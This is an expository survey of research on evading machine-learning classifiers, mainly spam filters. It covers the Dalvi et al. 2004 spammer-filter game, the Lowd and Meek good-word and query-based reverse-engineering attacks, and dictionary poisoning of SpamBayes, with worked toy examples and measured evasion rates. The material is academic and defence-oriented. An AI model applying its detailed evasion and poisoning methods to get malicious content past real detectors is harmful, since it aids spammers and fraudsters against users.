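# Worst-case evasion models for classifiers, from Dalvi et al. (2004) to later feature-space attacks

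## Classifiers that face an opponent

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into classes. Spam filters, malware scanners and fraud detectors are classifiers with two classes, malicious and innocent, and they usually learn the difference from past examples people have labelled. Some of the people who produce the inputs want the classifier to get them wrong. Once a filter starts to catch a spammer's messages, the spammer rewrites them. An evasion attack is a change like this, made after the classifier has been trained, that causes it to label a malicious input innocent. Since 2004 researchers have studied evasion as a game in which an attacker alters the numbers that represent an input, subject to some penalty or limit, and the classifier's builder tries to do well against the best alteration available.

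Ordinary machine learning does not account for such an attacker. It assumes that the data a classifier meets in use will follow the same distribution as the data it learned from, which Barreno, Nelson and colleagues (2006), in *Can Machine Learning Be Secure?*, call stationarity. Data can also drift without an attacker, and some learning methods track this drift. But as Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues (2004) pointed out in *Adversarial Classification*, those methods do not let the change depend on the classifier itself, and a spammer's changes do.

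### From an email to a score

Before a filter can judge an email, software turns the email into a list of numbers called a feature vector. Wittel and Wu, in *On Attacking Statistical Spam Filters*, describe the usual method, known as the bag of words. Each position in the list stands for a word or some other trait of the message and holds either a 1 or a 0, for present or absent, or a real number such as a frequency. The list does not record word order, and in practice it is long. Lowd and Meek, in *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters*, trained filters on 490,000 messages labelled by Hotmail users and had just under 290,000 features after discarding any that occurred fewer than ten times.

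The feature space is the set of all possible feature vectors, and the problem space is the set of actual emails, programs and documents. In most evasion models, the attacker edits the feature vector directly, which is called a feature-space attack. However, not every edited vector corresponds to a real object that still does what its maker wants.

A linear classifier gives every feature a weight, multiplies each feature's value by its weight and adds up the results:

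s(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

The filter flags a message if its score s(x) exceeds a threshold. Naive Bayes, the most popular kind of spam filter when Lowd and Meek wrote, has this form. Its weight for a word is essentially the logarithm of the ratio of the word's frequency in spam to its frequency in legitimate mail. Words more common in legitimate mail therefore get negative weights, and a word about seven times as common in spam gets a weight of about +2. Other methods, such as logistic regression (which Lowd and Meek call maximum entropy), also produce a list of weights and a threshold, but they choose all the weights together to fit the labels.

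A toy filter with four features will serve as the running example. Its threshold is 0.

| Word | Weight | Original spam | Spam with two words added |
|---|---|---|---|
| free | +2 | present | present |
| offer | +1.5 | present | present |
| meeting | −1.5 | absent | present |
| thesis | −2.5 | absent | present |
| Score | | 3.5 | −0.5 |

The original message contains "free" and "offer", scores 2 + 1.5 = 3.5, and ends up in the spam folder. The spammer then adds "meeting" and "thesis" below the sales pitch. The pitch is unchanged, but the score is now 3.5 − 1.5 − 2.5 = −0.5 and the message gets through.

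### Errors and losses

Letting that message through is a false negative, a malicious input labelled innocent. The opposite mistake, a legitimate message labelled spam, is a false positive. Moving the threshold makes one mistake less common and the other more common. With a threshold of −1, the toy filter would catch the altered spam, but it would also block a student's message, "are you free to talk about my thesis", which has the same score, 2 − 2.5 = −0.5.

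The two mistakes are rarely equally harmful. Brückner, Kanzow and Scheffer (2012), in *Static Prediction Games for Adversarial Learning Problems*, observe that handling legitimate mail correctly can be critical to an email provider's business, while a missed spam message mostly adds to processing and storage costs. Comparing two filters is therefore of little use unless both have the same false positive rate, the share of legitimate mail that they block. Lowd and Meek fixed theirs at 10%, a high rate that was partly due to users mislabelling messages.

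To train a classifier, its builder needs a number for how bad each answer is. That number is the loss. The zero-one loss is simply 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, and it is awkward to minimise because it jumps at the threshold and is flat everywhere else, so that a small improvement in the weights usually leaves no trace in it. Many methods use the hinge loss instead. Write y = +1 for spam and y = −1 for legitimate mail; then

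hinge loss = max(0, 1 − y·s(x))

The hinge loss is zero only if the score is on the correct side of 0 by at least 1, and it rises linearly from that point as the score moves the wrong way. In the example, the original message, at 3.5, has a loss of 0, and the altered one, at −0.5, has a loss of 1.5. A spam message that scored 0.4 would be classified correctly but still have a loss of 0.6, because its score is within 1 of the boundary. Globerson and Roweis (2006) note in *Nightmare at Test Time* that the hinge loss is never smaller than the zero-one loss, so reducing the total hinge loss also lowers an upper bound on the number of training errors. The support vector machine, a standard linear classifier, minimises the hinge loss plus a penalty on large weights.

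A filter with a low error rate on ordinary mail can still be easy to evade. At the same false positive rate, Lowd and Meek's logistic regression filter missed 31% fewer spam messages than their naive Bayes filter, but its weights were far more extreme. They rescaled both filters so that a total weight of −1 would move the median blocked spam message past the threshold. On that scale, the most negative feature weight was −0.13 in the naive Bayes filter and −0.63 in the logistic regression filter. Adding the right feature could therefore move the median blocked message nearly two thirds of the way to the logistic regression filter's threshold.

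### Evasion and tampering with training data

Spammers found the weak points of such filters by trial and error before anyone had modeled the attacks. Some disguised suspicious words. A message that offers "vi@gra" does not set the feature for the ordinary spelling, so the positive weight of that word drops out of the sum. Wittel and Wu list several ways to do this, including spaces inside words, HTML layout tricks and unusual character encodings. Other spammers left the suspicious words alone and added innocent ones, as in the running example.

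Adding words to spam helps it get past a filter only if they are the right words. Lowd and Meek found that the average dictionary word had a positive weight in both of their filters, so random words made a message look more like spam, partly because much spam already contained them. Words that were frequent in ordinary English text and rare in a public archive of spam worked better. They estimated that 112 such words from Reuters news would get the median blocked message past naive Bayes, and that 149 from Usenet postings would get it past logistic regression, without any access to either filter. Results varied considerably between products. Wittel and Wu made 1,000 versions of one short spam message, each with 100 common English words added. SpamBayes passed 943 of them as legitimate and marked the other 57 as unsure, while CRM114 caught all 1,000.

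All of these attacks are evasion, in which the attacker changes the message but not the classifier's weights. An attacker can also change the weights by adding chosen examples to the training data, which is usually called poisoning. In *Adversarial Machine Learning*, the terminology of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) distinguish the two by stage, with poisoning at training and evasion at deployment. Barreno and colleagues made much the same distinction in 2006, calling attacks "causative" if they alter training and "exploratory" if they do not. They also separated attacks by the damage done, since some attackers want false negatives and others want so many errors of every kind that people switch the system off.

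Nelson, Barreno and colleagues, in *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter*, showed how the second kind of damage can happen. They added emails containing an entire English dictionary, 98,568 words, to the mail on which SpamBayes trains. These emails were correctly labeled as spam, but retraining on them raised the spam score of every word they contained, so ordinary mail began to look like spam. With 101 such emails in a training set of 10,000, they judged that most users would gain nothing from keeping the filter. The figure of 1% somewhat understates how much text the attack added, because 204 of these emails held about seven times as many words as all the original mail together.

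The same message can serve both purposes. If a spammer adds innocent words to get past the filter and the user marks the message as spam, the filter retrains and those words then count against legitimate senders. Virus Bulletin's *Does Bayesian poisoning exist?* (2006) describes two tests in which added common words lowered a filter's precision, the share of flagged messages that really are spam, from 84% to 67% and from 94% to 84%, because the filter had started flagging too many messages. This is a problem for the builder because frequent retraining was also the defence that looked most promising in Lowd and Meek's preliminary trials.

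In evasion models, the attacker acts after the classifier has finished training and cannot alter its training data. If the builder later retrains the classifier, that counts as a further move in the game.

### Three choices in every model

Every model of evasion has to settle what the attacker may change, what the attacker wants, and who moves first.

A model of evasion has to limit how the attacker can change an input. If an attacker could freely turn any feature vector into any other, every malicious input would become a copy of an innocent one and no classifier could tell them apart. A model can set the limit through a manipulation cost c(x, x′) for turning the vector x into x′. In Dalvi and colleagues' model, for instance, each altered feature adds to the cost, and the attacker acts only if the gain exceeds the total. The cost represents a real constraint, since a spammer has to preserve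 the message and an advertisement too heavily disguised to read won't sell anything.

Other models use an attack budget, such as the maximum number of features that may change. Globerson and Roweis allow the deletion of up to K features from any input. The budget determines the attack set, which contains the only altered versions of an input that the attacker can use, all at no cost. Capping a cost function at some amount B turns it into a budget, with every vector within the cap forming the attack set. The resulting model no longer accounts for whether the attacker would find a change worth making.

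A model must also include an assumption about whose inputs can change. In *Nash Equilibria of Static Prediction Games*, Brückner and Scheffer hold legitimate messages fixed in their spam model because spammers can rewrite only their own messages. Globerson and Roweis, who considered failing sensors as well as spammers, allow features to be deleted from any input.

As for what the attacker wants, the simplest assumption is that it wants whatever hurts the classifier most. For an input x with label y and attack set A(x), the worst-case loss is then

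max over x′ in A(x) of loss(s(x′), y)

and a minimax classifier is the one whose largest possible loss is smallest. No spammer has quite this aim. A filter's builder wants few errors and a spammer wants revenue, and Brückner and Scheffer describe these goals as "conflicting, but not the exact negatives of each other". The difference shows up in behaviour. A spammer who earns money from delivered messages has no reason to go on adding words once the score has dropped below the threshold, as each further word takes effort and may put off buyers. An attacker who maximises the hinge loss carries on until the attack set runs out, because every further drop in the score adds to the loss. So the attack that is best for the attacker need not be the worst one for the classifier.

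Brückner and colleagues conclude that minimax is too pessimistic against an opponent who only seeks a profit. Brückner and Scheffer grant that it is still useful against those opponents who want to do harm, even to their own detriment, and when the builder knows nothing about the opponent's goals. In the second case, minimax gives the lowest guaranteed upper bound on the loss, whatever those goals are. The guarantee covers only the attack set in the model, so its value depends on how well that set is chosen.

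In a Stackelberg game, one player commits first and the other sees that choice before responding. If the classifier moves first, the attacker can study its finished weights. The minimax calculation assumes this order, since the attacker's maximum comes after the choice of classifier. Brückner and colleagues think this usually overstates the attacker's knowledge, because neither email providers nor credit card companies publish a full account of their defences. Vassilev and colleagues, who call such attacks white-box, also regard the assumption as very strong, and keep it for testing systems against the worst adversary. Secrecy is a weak defence, however. Barreno and colleagues assume that the attacker knows the learning algorithm, and they doubt that hiding the training data gains much. Lowd and Meek's word lists give this doubt some support, because they were compiled from public text and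 public spam.

The players may instead move at the same time, so each must choose based on a guess about the other. The usual solution is a Nash equilibrium, a pair of choices from which neither player gains by changing only its own. The appropriate order depends on the application. A spammer with an account behind the target filter can test messages before the real mailing, so the filter is in effect fixed first. Where a provider can retrain on each new wave of spam, Brückner and colleagues suggest repeated rounds of the simultaneous game. Dalvi and colleagues chose a different order, in which the builder starts with a filter designed with no attacker in mind, the attacker replies, and the builder then prepares a new filter for that reply.

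## The 2004 game between spam filter and spammer

Dalvi and colleagues worked out the three moves of their game for naive Bayes filters and tested them on real email. The spammer responds to the first filter by making the edits that get each blocked message through with the least effort. The builder then designs the second filter assuming the spammer has made exactly those edits.

### What each player gains and pays

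For every message, the builder receives a utility U_C(answer, truth), where + stands for spam and − for legitimate mail. Correct answers have positive utility and mistakes have negative utility. In the experiments, a correct answer was worth 1, a missed spam message −1, and a blocked legitimate message −10, −100 or −1,000. Measuring a feature can also reduce the builder's utility. This would matter in counter-terrorism, where a measurement can take a lot of staff and equipment, but measuring an email's features takes almost no resources, so the experiments did not test that part of the model.

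The spammer earns U_A(−, +) when a spam message gets through and U_A(+, +), which is zero or negative, when the filter catches it. Legitimate mail earns the spammer nothing, and the spammer cannot alter it. Changing feature i from xᵢ to xᵢ′ costs Wᵢ(xᵢ, xᵢ′), and the manipulation cost of a whole message is the sum of these:

c(x, x′) = W₁(x₁, x₁′) + W₂(x₂, x₂′) + … + Wₙ(xₙ, xₙ′)

Each player wants the highest average utility after costs. A blocked legitimate message hurts the filter's builder without helping the spammer, so their goals are not exact opposites.

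### The cheapest camouflage

Naive Bayes treats the features as independent of one another within each class. The logarithm of the odds that a message is spam is then a simple sum:

LO(x) = ln [P(+) / P(−)] + Σ ln [P(xᵢ | +) / P(xᵢ | −)]

The first term reflects how much of all mail is spam, and each later term is the contribution of one feature. To maximise expected utility, the filter should flag a message when the odds of spam exceed

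[U_C(−, −) − U_C(+, −)] / [U_C(+, +) − U_C(−, +)]

With a penalty of 10 for blocking legitimate mail, this ratio is (1 + 10) / (1 + 1) = 5.5, so the filter flags a message only if it is more than 5.5 times as likely to be spam as not. Penalties of 100 and 1,000 raise the required odds to 50.5 and 500.5. The gap is LO(x) minus the logarithm of this ratio, and the filter flags every message whose gap is positive. The toy filter's threshold is 0, so the gap of the message with "free" and "offer" is its score, 3.5.

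Each edit open to the spammer has a cost and produces some drop in the log-odds. Write δ(e) = 1 if the spammer makes edit e and 0 if not. The spammer's problem is then to

minimise Σ cost(e) · δ(e)
subject to Σ drop(e) · δ(e) ≥ gap(x), with at most one edit per feature.

This is an integer program because the spammer must make each edit in full or not at all. Dalvi and colleagues call its solution the minimum cost camouflage of x, and the cost of that solution is the message's minimum evasion cost.

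If every edit costs the same, the spammer can simply make the edits with the largest drops until they cover the gap. Unequal costs make the problem much harder. Suppose the gap is 3.5 and the three possible edits have drops of 3, 3.5 and 1, at costs of 3, 4 and 2. The first edit gives the largest drop per unit of cost but doesn't cover the gap, and adding the third brings the total cost to 5. The second edit alone covers the gap at a cost of 4. Problems of this type include the knapsack problem, which is to choose items of different weights and values to get the most value under a weight limit. The spammer's problem is therefore NP-hard, which means that no known method solves every case in time that grows only polynomially with the size of the input.

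An approximate solution is much cheaper to compute. First, round all the drops to whole numbers of small steps. Let F(i, w) be the lowest cost of reducing the log-odds by w steps using only the first i features. For feature i the spammer either leaves the value alone, at no cost and with no drop, or changes it to one of its other values, so

F(i, w) = min over xᵢ′ of [Wᵢ(xᵢ, xᵢ′) + F(i − 1, w − dropᵢ(xᵢ′))]

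F is 0 once w reaches zero or less, and infinite if the features run out before then. A program that stores each value of F computes it only once. The running time is at most proportional to the number of steps in the gap times the total number of feature values. This is consistent with the hardness result, because a more exact answer requires finer steps, which increases the number of steps.

The toy message has a gap of 7 steps of 0.5 each. Adding "thesis" covers 5 steps and adding "meeting" covers 3. Neither is enough alone, so the minimum-cost camouflage adds both words.

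The spammer sends the camouflaged version only if the filter would catch the original and the cost of the camouflage is less than the gain from getting through, U_A(−, +) − U_A(+, +). Sometimes the spammer can rule out camouflage without computing the minimum-cost set of edits. If the gain is 20 and the message's score is 30 above the filter's threshold, the edits must lower the score by an average of at least 1.5 per unit of cost. If no edit is that efficient, the spammer leaves the message unchanged.

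### A filter that expects the camouflage

In the third move the builder needs to update just one of the probabilities in the filter. The spammer's edits do not affect how much mail is spam or what legitimate mail looks like. They affect only P(x′ | +), the probability that a spam message arrives in the form x′. If A(x) is the version the spammer sends in place of x, the new probability is

P_A(x′ | +) = Σ P(x | +), summed over every x with A(x) = x′

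The probability of a camouflaged message x′ is therefore the sum of the probabilities of all the originals that the spammer would turn into it. The message x′ is itself one of these originals only if the spammer would leave it unchanged, either because the old filter passes it or because disguising it isn't worthwhile.

The new filter flags x′ if

P(+) · P_A(x′ | +) · [U_C(+, +) − U_C(−, +)] > P(−) · P(x′ | −) · [U_C(−, −) − U_C(+, −)]

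which is the old rule with P_A in place of P. (The algorithm printed in the paper has U_C(−, +) where it needs U_C(+, −). Taken literally, this would remove the penalty for blocking legitimate mail from the decision.)

To apply this to the running example, assume that 64% of mail is spam, that both mistakes are equally bad, and that words occur at these rates:

| Word | Share of spam containing it | Share of legitimate mail containing it | Weight |
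|---|---|---|---|
| free | 50% | 12% | +2 |
| offer | 40% | 13% | +1.5 |
| meeting | 5% | 19% | −1.5 |
| thesis | 2% | 20% | −2.5 |

These rates reproduce the toy filter's weights and its threshold of 0, apart from rounding. (The absence of a word is evidence too, so its weight is the contribution of its presence minus the contribution of its absence.) Adding a word costs 1 and a delivered message earns 20. Out of 100,000 emails, the ones that contain both "free" and "offer" divide up as follows:

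| Other words in the message | Old score | Legitimate | Spam as written | Spam as sent | New filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 3.5 | 364 | 11,917 | 0 | passes |
| meeting | 2.0 | 85 | 627 | 0 | passes |
| thesis | 1.0 | 91 | 243 | 0 | passes |
| meeting and thesis | −0.5 | 21 | 13 | 12,800 | flags |

The old filter catches the spam in the first three rows, so the spammer adds whatever is missing to make all of it match the last row. Spam outnumbers legitimate mail in that row by 12,800 to 21, so the new filter flags messages of that form. No spam should now arrive with only "free" and "offer", as in the first row, so the new filter passes messages with that combination, even though it is the original, undisguised sales pitch. The 364 legitimate messages in that row, which the old filter blocked, now get through.

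The new filter blocks the student's message "are you free to talk about my thesis", which the old filter delivered. A spammer whose message contains only "free" would add "thesis", so about 18,240 spam messages now arrive in the same form as the student's, against 609 legitimate ones. Such collisions are unavoidable with a vocabulary of four words. They should be much rarer with a full vocabulary, because few legitimate messages will contain exactly the words that a spammer would have chosen.

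A full vocabulary creates a different problem, since x′ could have an exponential number of possible originals. Two facts shorten the search. The cheapest camouflage contains no unnecessary edits, so undoing any one of them must put the message back above the old threshold. If undoing a change does not do this, the builder can rule it out. The second fact concerns messages that are partway there. If x′ is the cheapest camouflage of x, it is also the cheapest camouflage of any message that already has some of the same edits. Otherwise the spammer could have started from x, gone through the partway message and ended at the better disguise for less. (This step requires that a direct change never costs more than the same change made through an intermediate value, which Dalvi and colleagues assume.)

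As a result, the builder can test the changes one at a time. Let G be the set of changes that, when undone alone, give a message whose cheapest camouflage is x′. Every possible original differs from x′ only by changes in G. Adding up the probabilities of the originals that differ by one change gives a lower bound on the inherited probability, and adding up every combination gives an upper bound. If each feature in G has one possible earlier value, the upper bound is

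P(x′ | +) · [Π (1 + rᵢ) − 1]

where rᵢ is the probability of x′ with change i undone, divided by P(x′ | +). In the example, removing "thesis" gives r = 49 and removing "meeting" gives r = 19, so the upper bound is 0.0002 × (50 × 20 − 1) = 0.1998, or about 12,787 of the 100,000 emails. The lower bound is 627 + 243 = 870. Even 870 is far more than 21, so the builder can flag the message without examining any combinations. When the two bounds disagree and G is small, the builder can check the combinations individually. In the experiments the lower bound alone worked well.

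### Results on two collections of email

The larger collection was Ling-Spam, with 2,412 legitimate messages and 481 spam. In *An Evaluation of Naive Bayesian Anti-Spam Filtering*, Androutsopoulos, Koutsias and colleagues had built it by mixing spam that one of them had received with messages from a moderated mailing list for linguists. They acknowledged that the list was more specialised than most people's mail, although it also carried job postings, software announcements and occasional angry replies. A narrow subject probably helps both sides, because the filter can learn what linguists write about and the spammer can borrow their vocabulary. The second collection, Email-Data, held 642 legitimate messages about conferences and jobs and 789 spam. Dalvi and colleagues used ten-fold cross-validation, splitting each collection into ten parts and testing on each part in turn after training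 on the other nine.

They gave the spammer a gain of 20 for each delivered message and tried three kinds of edit:

- adding words, at a cost of 1 each;
- adding words at 0.1 per character, as if the spammer paid by the length of the message;
- replacing words with synonyms from WordNet, a lexical database of English, at a cost of 1 each.

In the paper's model, the spammer's gain was enough to offset adding or replacing 20 words, or 200 characters. Each cell in the table below gives the number of spam messages missed in Ling-Spam, then the number of legitimate messages blocked.

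| Spammer's edits | Filter | Penalty 10 | Penalty 100 | Penalty 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | naive Bayes | 94 / 2 | 124 / 1 | 165 / 1 |
| added words | naive Bayes | 481 / 2 | 481 / 1 | 481 / 1 |
| added words | adversary-aware | 93 / 0 | 123 / 0 | 164 / 0 |
| added words, by length | naive Bayes | 477 / 2 | 477 / 1 | 477 / 1 |
| added words, by length | adversary-aware | 94 / 0 | 124 / 0 | 165 / 0 |
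| synonyms | naive Bayes | 408 / 2 | 413 / 1 | 414 / 1 |
| synonyms | adversary-aware | 164 / 1 | 196 / 0 | 229 / 0 |

By adding words, the spammer got every spam message past naive Bayes. On the same mail, the adversary-aware filter missed 93 spam messages, one fewer than naive Bayes had missed before the attack. This is close to what the model predicts. The spammer had no need to disguise the 94 messages that naive Bayes already missed and so sent them unchanged, and the adversary-aware filter caught nearly all the others. Substituting synonyms got fewer messages past naive Bayes, but the adversary-aware filter still missed 164.

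The recovery is so complete partly because the spammer in the test matched the one in the model, with the same costs, the same gain and the same old filter as a target. The experiment shows that the builder can do the calculation quickly and that it works when the assumptions hold. It provides no evidence about spammers who add more words than necessary or pick them from a newspaper.

The new filter also blocked fewer legitimate messages, for the reason given in the example. Once the builder expects spam to arrive in disguise, a legitimate message that resembles undisguised spam is no longer suspicious. Naveiro, Redondo and colleagues, in *Adversarial classification: An adversarial risk analysis approach*, found the same effect with a related filter on another collection, Spambase, and explained it in the same way. In Ling-Spam, the effect involves very few messages. With a penalty of 1,000,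 the average utility calculated from the counts in the table is 0.54 for naive Bayes on untouched mail and 0.89 for the new filter on mail with added words. Almost all of the difference comes from a single legitimate email that naive Bayes blocked.

On Email-Data, the attacks pushed the average utility of naive Bayes below zero because more than half of that collection was spam. The new filter still caught a large percentage of the spam. Most of the calculations took less than 5 milliseconds per email, but the spammer's search took around 500 when longer words carried a higher penalty. To imitate mail that changes for ordinary reasons, Dalvi and colleagues also trained both filters on Ling-Spam and tested them on Email-Data. The results were only marginally worse than when they trained on Email-Data itself.

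### One reply each

The new filter is the best reply to one particular spammer. If that spammer finds out about it, the best reply is to stop editing, because the plain sales pitch now gets through. The builder's best reply to that is the original naive Bayes filter, and the spammer's best reply to naive Bayes is to add "meeting" and "thesis" again. In the four-word example no pair of fixed choices is stable, so there is no Nash equilibrium unless the players randomise. Pinot, Ettedgui and colleagues (2020), in *Randomization matters*, later proved a general result of this kind for attackers who are penalised for their changes. The mechanism is the same, because the best classifier relabels as innocent whatever region the attacker has just left.

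Dritsoula, Loiseau and Musacchio (2016) similarly point out in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of Adversarial Classification* that each player in the 2004 solution can adapt only once. Ríos Insua and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Machine Learning: Bayesian Perspectives*, call the solution "forward myopic" because each player answers the other's last move without looking further ahead.

Dalvi and colleagues chose this deliberately, mainly because of the number of possible strategies. With n yes-or-no features there are 2ⁿ feature vectors, and a classifier can label each of them either way, so there are 2 to the power 2ⁿ classifiers. Four words give 16 vectors and 65,536 classifiers. Ten words give 1,024 vectors, and the number of classifiers has 309 digits. The best methods they knew for finding a Nash equilibrium in a general game could take time exponential in the number of strategies, and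 so triply exponential in n. They also objected that an equilibrium strategy assumes the opponent plays perfectly, which they thought highly unrealistic for spammers, and gives no guidance when the opponent doesn't.

Dalvi et al. state one existence theorem, but omit the proof for lack of space. If, for any two messages x and x′, the spammer either can turn x into x′ at a cost of 1 or cannot do it at all, the game always has a Nash equilibrium, and a computer can find it in time polynomial in the number of possible messages. The four-word example meets this condition if adding any set of words costs 1, but it has no stable pair of fixed choices, so the theorem must allow randomised strategies. The result has limited practical use because the number of possible messages is exponential in the number of features, and the calculation requires the exact probability of every message, which neither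 player would have. Later models that restrict the players' choices or give them different payoffs have equilibria that researchers can compute.

### Retraining in rounds

Real filters and spammers keep responding to each other, so Dalvi and colleagues simulated a contest of several rounds on Ling-Spam, using the version in which the spammer adds words. Their method could not compute the spammer's best reply to the adversary-aware filter, so after each round they approximated that filter by training a new naive Bayes filter on the labels it had just given. For the next round, the spammer modified the original spam to evade the naive Bayes filter, and the builder derived the next adversary-aware filter from the same naive Bayes filter.

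Kantarcioglu, Xi and Clifton, in *A Game Theoretical Framework for Adversarial Learning*, objected that the spammer in this scheme never responds to the adaptive filter. The 2004 paper's defence is that the imitation performed about as well as the filter it imitated, so the spammer was at least not attacking a poor filter. But two filters with similar accuracy on one batch of mail can have different weak points, which are what an attacker looks for.

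In every round, the adversary-aware filter did significantly better than the naive Bayes filter the spammer was targeting, and the gap was largest with a penalty of 1,000. With that penalty, the game never settled, and the filter builder's utility alternated between two values.

The toy example shows why. In the first round, "meeting" and "thesis" have the most negative weights, so the spammer adds them to every message. The adversary-aware filter catches these messages, so both words are common in the spam when a naive Bayes filter is trained on its labels. Their weights rise, and they stop being useful to the spammer. In the second round the spammer adds other words, and "meeting" and "thesis" become rare in spam again. The next naive Bayes filter gives them negative weights, and the spammer goes back to them in the third round.

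Every retraining here uses only the latest batch of mail, so the filter's training data contains no examples of tricks from two rounds earlier. The oscillation is therefore partly a product of the set-up, and keeping old spam in the training data might well dampen it. The oscillation is still a reason to be cautious about frequent retraining, which had looked like the most promising defence in Lowd and Meek's trials.

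In *Nash Equilibria and Pitfalls of Adversarial Training in Adversarial Robustness Games*, Balcan, Pukdee and colleagues (2022) proved that a related process can fail to settle for a linear classifier trained on the hinge loss. Its features average μ in one class and −μ in the other, and the attacker can shift every feature of every input by up to ε, with no penalty for doing so. If ε is larger than |μ|, the attacker can push a feature's average past zero, so that it indicates the wrong class. A classifier trained on the shifted data then reverses the feature's weight, the attacker reverses the shift, and so on. A positive weight in one round becomes zero or negative in the next. With enough such features and a strong enough penalty on large weights, the classifier never converges.

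Their attacker differs from a spammer who edits only spam and is penalized for each word changed, so the theorem does not cover the 2004 experiment. But in both cases the cause is that each side responds only to the other's latest move. Balcan and colleagues also proved that their game has a Nash equilibrium, at which the classifier gives no weight to the features the attacker can reverse.

### What each player has to know

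Dalvi and colleagues assumed that both players know everything about the game, including the filter's probabilities, the cost of every edit and both players' utilities. They admitted that this was unlikely in practice, but thought each player could usually make a rough guess at the other's parameters.

Naveiro and colleagues regard shared knowledge as unrealistic in security and tested what happens without it. They used Spambase, which has 4,601 emails described by 54 words, and let the spammer add at most one word. One filter was built on the assumption that the spammer's beliefs were known exactly, as in the 2004 model. The other used a probability distribution over those beliefs. The researchers then varied how far the spammer's actual estimate of the chance of getting caught was from the assumed value. When the two were close, the filters did about equally well, provided that the second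 filter's distribution did not overstate the uncertainty. As the gap grew, the first filter lost accuracy, while the second stayed above 87% at every setting they tried. On Ling-Spam, with up to two added words, naive Bayes missed all of the spam. Their filter missed 5.7% of it but blocked about 4% of legitimate mail.

The model also assumes that the spammer believes the filter doesn't account for any attack. This is an odd fit with the first assumption, since the spammer knows every probability in the old filter and all of the builder's utilities but doesn't suspect that the builder might react. The assumption may be accurate for the first few days after a new filter goes live. After that, a spammer whose messages have stopped arriving has good reason to try something else, and the easiest thing to try is the original message, which the new filter lets through.

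The spam in the builder's training data also needs to be undisguised, because the calculation starts from P(x | +), the probability that a spammer would write message x if there were no filter. But according to the paper, spammers had already learned to insert innocent words and break up suspicious ones, so an archive of real spam from 2004 would have contained many disguised messages. A filter trained on that archive would treat the existing disguises as part of the spammer's natural style.

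The assumption that the spammer knows the filter is the easiest to relax. A spammer who has never seen the filter's weights can still send it test messages and see which ones arrive. In 2005, Lowd and Meek asked how many such tests a spammer needs to find a way past the filter that requires little change to the spam.

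## Finding the cheapest evasion by querying the classifier (from 2005)

In *Adversarial Learning*, Lowd and Meek (2005) called the fully informed attacker in Dalvi et al.'s 2004 game unrealistic, because real attackers have to learn about a classifier from prior knowledge, observation and experiment. They studied how attackers learn by experiment, and judged each evasion by how much more it costs than the one a fully informed spammer would choose.

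### The reverse engineering problem

Lowd and Meek named the attacker's problem adversarial classifier reverse engineering, or ACRE. The attacker starts with one input that the classifier labels malicious and one that it labels innocent. The attacker can then make membership queries, submitting any feature vector and learning its label, but never sees the score and so can't tell how close a rejected message was to passing.

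The attacker also has an ideal input xᵃ, such as the email with the best sales pitch, and pays for any departure from it according to a linear cost function:

a(x) = a₁|x₁ − x₁ᵃ| + a₂|x₂ − x₂ᵃ| + … + aₙ|xₙ − xₙᵃ|

Each aᵢ is the cost of changing feature i by one unit. Removing the product's name from an advertisement would cost more than removing most other words. If every aᵢ is 1, the cost function is uniform, and with yes-or-no features it counts the changed words. The paper's term for the minimum evasion cost is "minimal adversarial cost".

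A set of classifiers is ACRE learnable under a set of cost functions if a single algorithm can find an input of minimum evasion cost for every classifier and cost function. The number of queries may grow only polynomially with the number of features and with the length of the numbers that describe the classifier and the two starting inputs. If the algorithm only gets within a factor k of the minimum cost, the set is ACRE k-learnable. The definition doesn't limit computing time between queries. Unlike ordinary learning problems, ACRE doesn't require the attacker to learn the whole classifier.

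For some classifiers, an attacker can't find the cheapest evasion in a practical number of queries. For example, a classifier with n yes-or-no features might label exactly two vectors innocent. An attacker who starts with the higher-cost vector can find the other only by a lucky guess or by trying vectors one by one, and with 30 features there are over a billion. Nobody would use this classifier as a spam filter, since it blocks nearly everything, but it shows that no method can be guaranteed to find the cheapest evasion efficiently for every classifier, though linear classifiers are far more predictable.

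### Features that can take any value

Suppose the toy filter's features are amounts, with the same weights as before. The message with "free" and "offer" scores 3.5, and each unit of "thesis" lowers the score by 2.5. Adding 3.5 / 2.5 = 1.4 units therefore brings the score down to the threshold of 0, and the filter passes the message. Using "meeting" instead would take 2.33 units, because each unit lowers the score by only 1.5. A mixture of the two words would also take more units than "thesis" alone. In general, the attacker needs to change only the feature with the highest ratio of weight to cost, |wᵢ|/aᵢ.

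The proof shows that queries can identify this feature. The attacker changes the malicious example into the innocent one, one feature at a time. The label must flip at some step, and the vectors just before and after the flip differ in only one feature, so that feature's weight cannot be zero. Lowd and Meek call such a pair a sign witness because it also shows whether the weight is positive or negative. A binary search along that feature locates the boundary. The attacker then starts a known distance from the boundary and measures how far each of the other features has to move before the label changes. Features with larger weights have to move less. At a point 2.5 above the toy filter's threshold, "thesis" has to rise by 1 and "meeting" by 1.67, so the weight of "meeting" is 0.6 times that of "thesis".

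These measurements are approximate, but each extra query in a binary search halves the remaining interval. The attacker can therefore get within a factor of 1 + ε of the minimum evasion cost, for any ε above zero, using polynomially many queries. The argument assumes that the attacker can change a single feature as far as necessary, but a spammer can add the word "thesis" to a real email only so many times before it no longer works as an advertisement.

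### Words that are present or absent

With yes-or-no features, the attacker can use each change only once, and "thesis" alone no longer gets the toy message through. Measuring the weights also becomes much harder. Lowd and Meek proved that deciding whether a feature ever affects the label is NP-complete, by a reduction from the subset sum problem, which asks whether some numbers in a set of whole numbers add up to a given target. Take a filter with weights 3, 5 and 8, a threshold of 11, and a fourth feature with a weight of 0.5. The fourth feature matters only when the others add up to exactly 11, as 3 and 8 do. If the threshold were 10, no combination would reach it exactly, and the fourth feature would never change the label. With hundreds of large weights, finding out whether such a combination exists can be very hard, even for someone who knows the weights.

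An attacker doesn't need this knowledge, because changing a feature that never affects the label doesn't help a message evade the classifier. For uniform costs, Lowd and Meek gave an algorithm that always finds an evasion with at most twice the minimum cost. It starts from the innocent example and lists every difference from the ideal message. It then undoes any unnecessary change and replaces any two changes with a single new one if the message still passes. It stops when neither step is possible.

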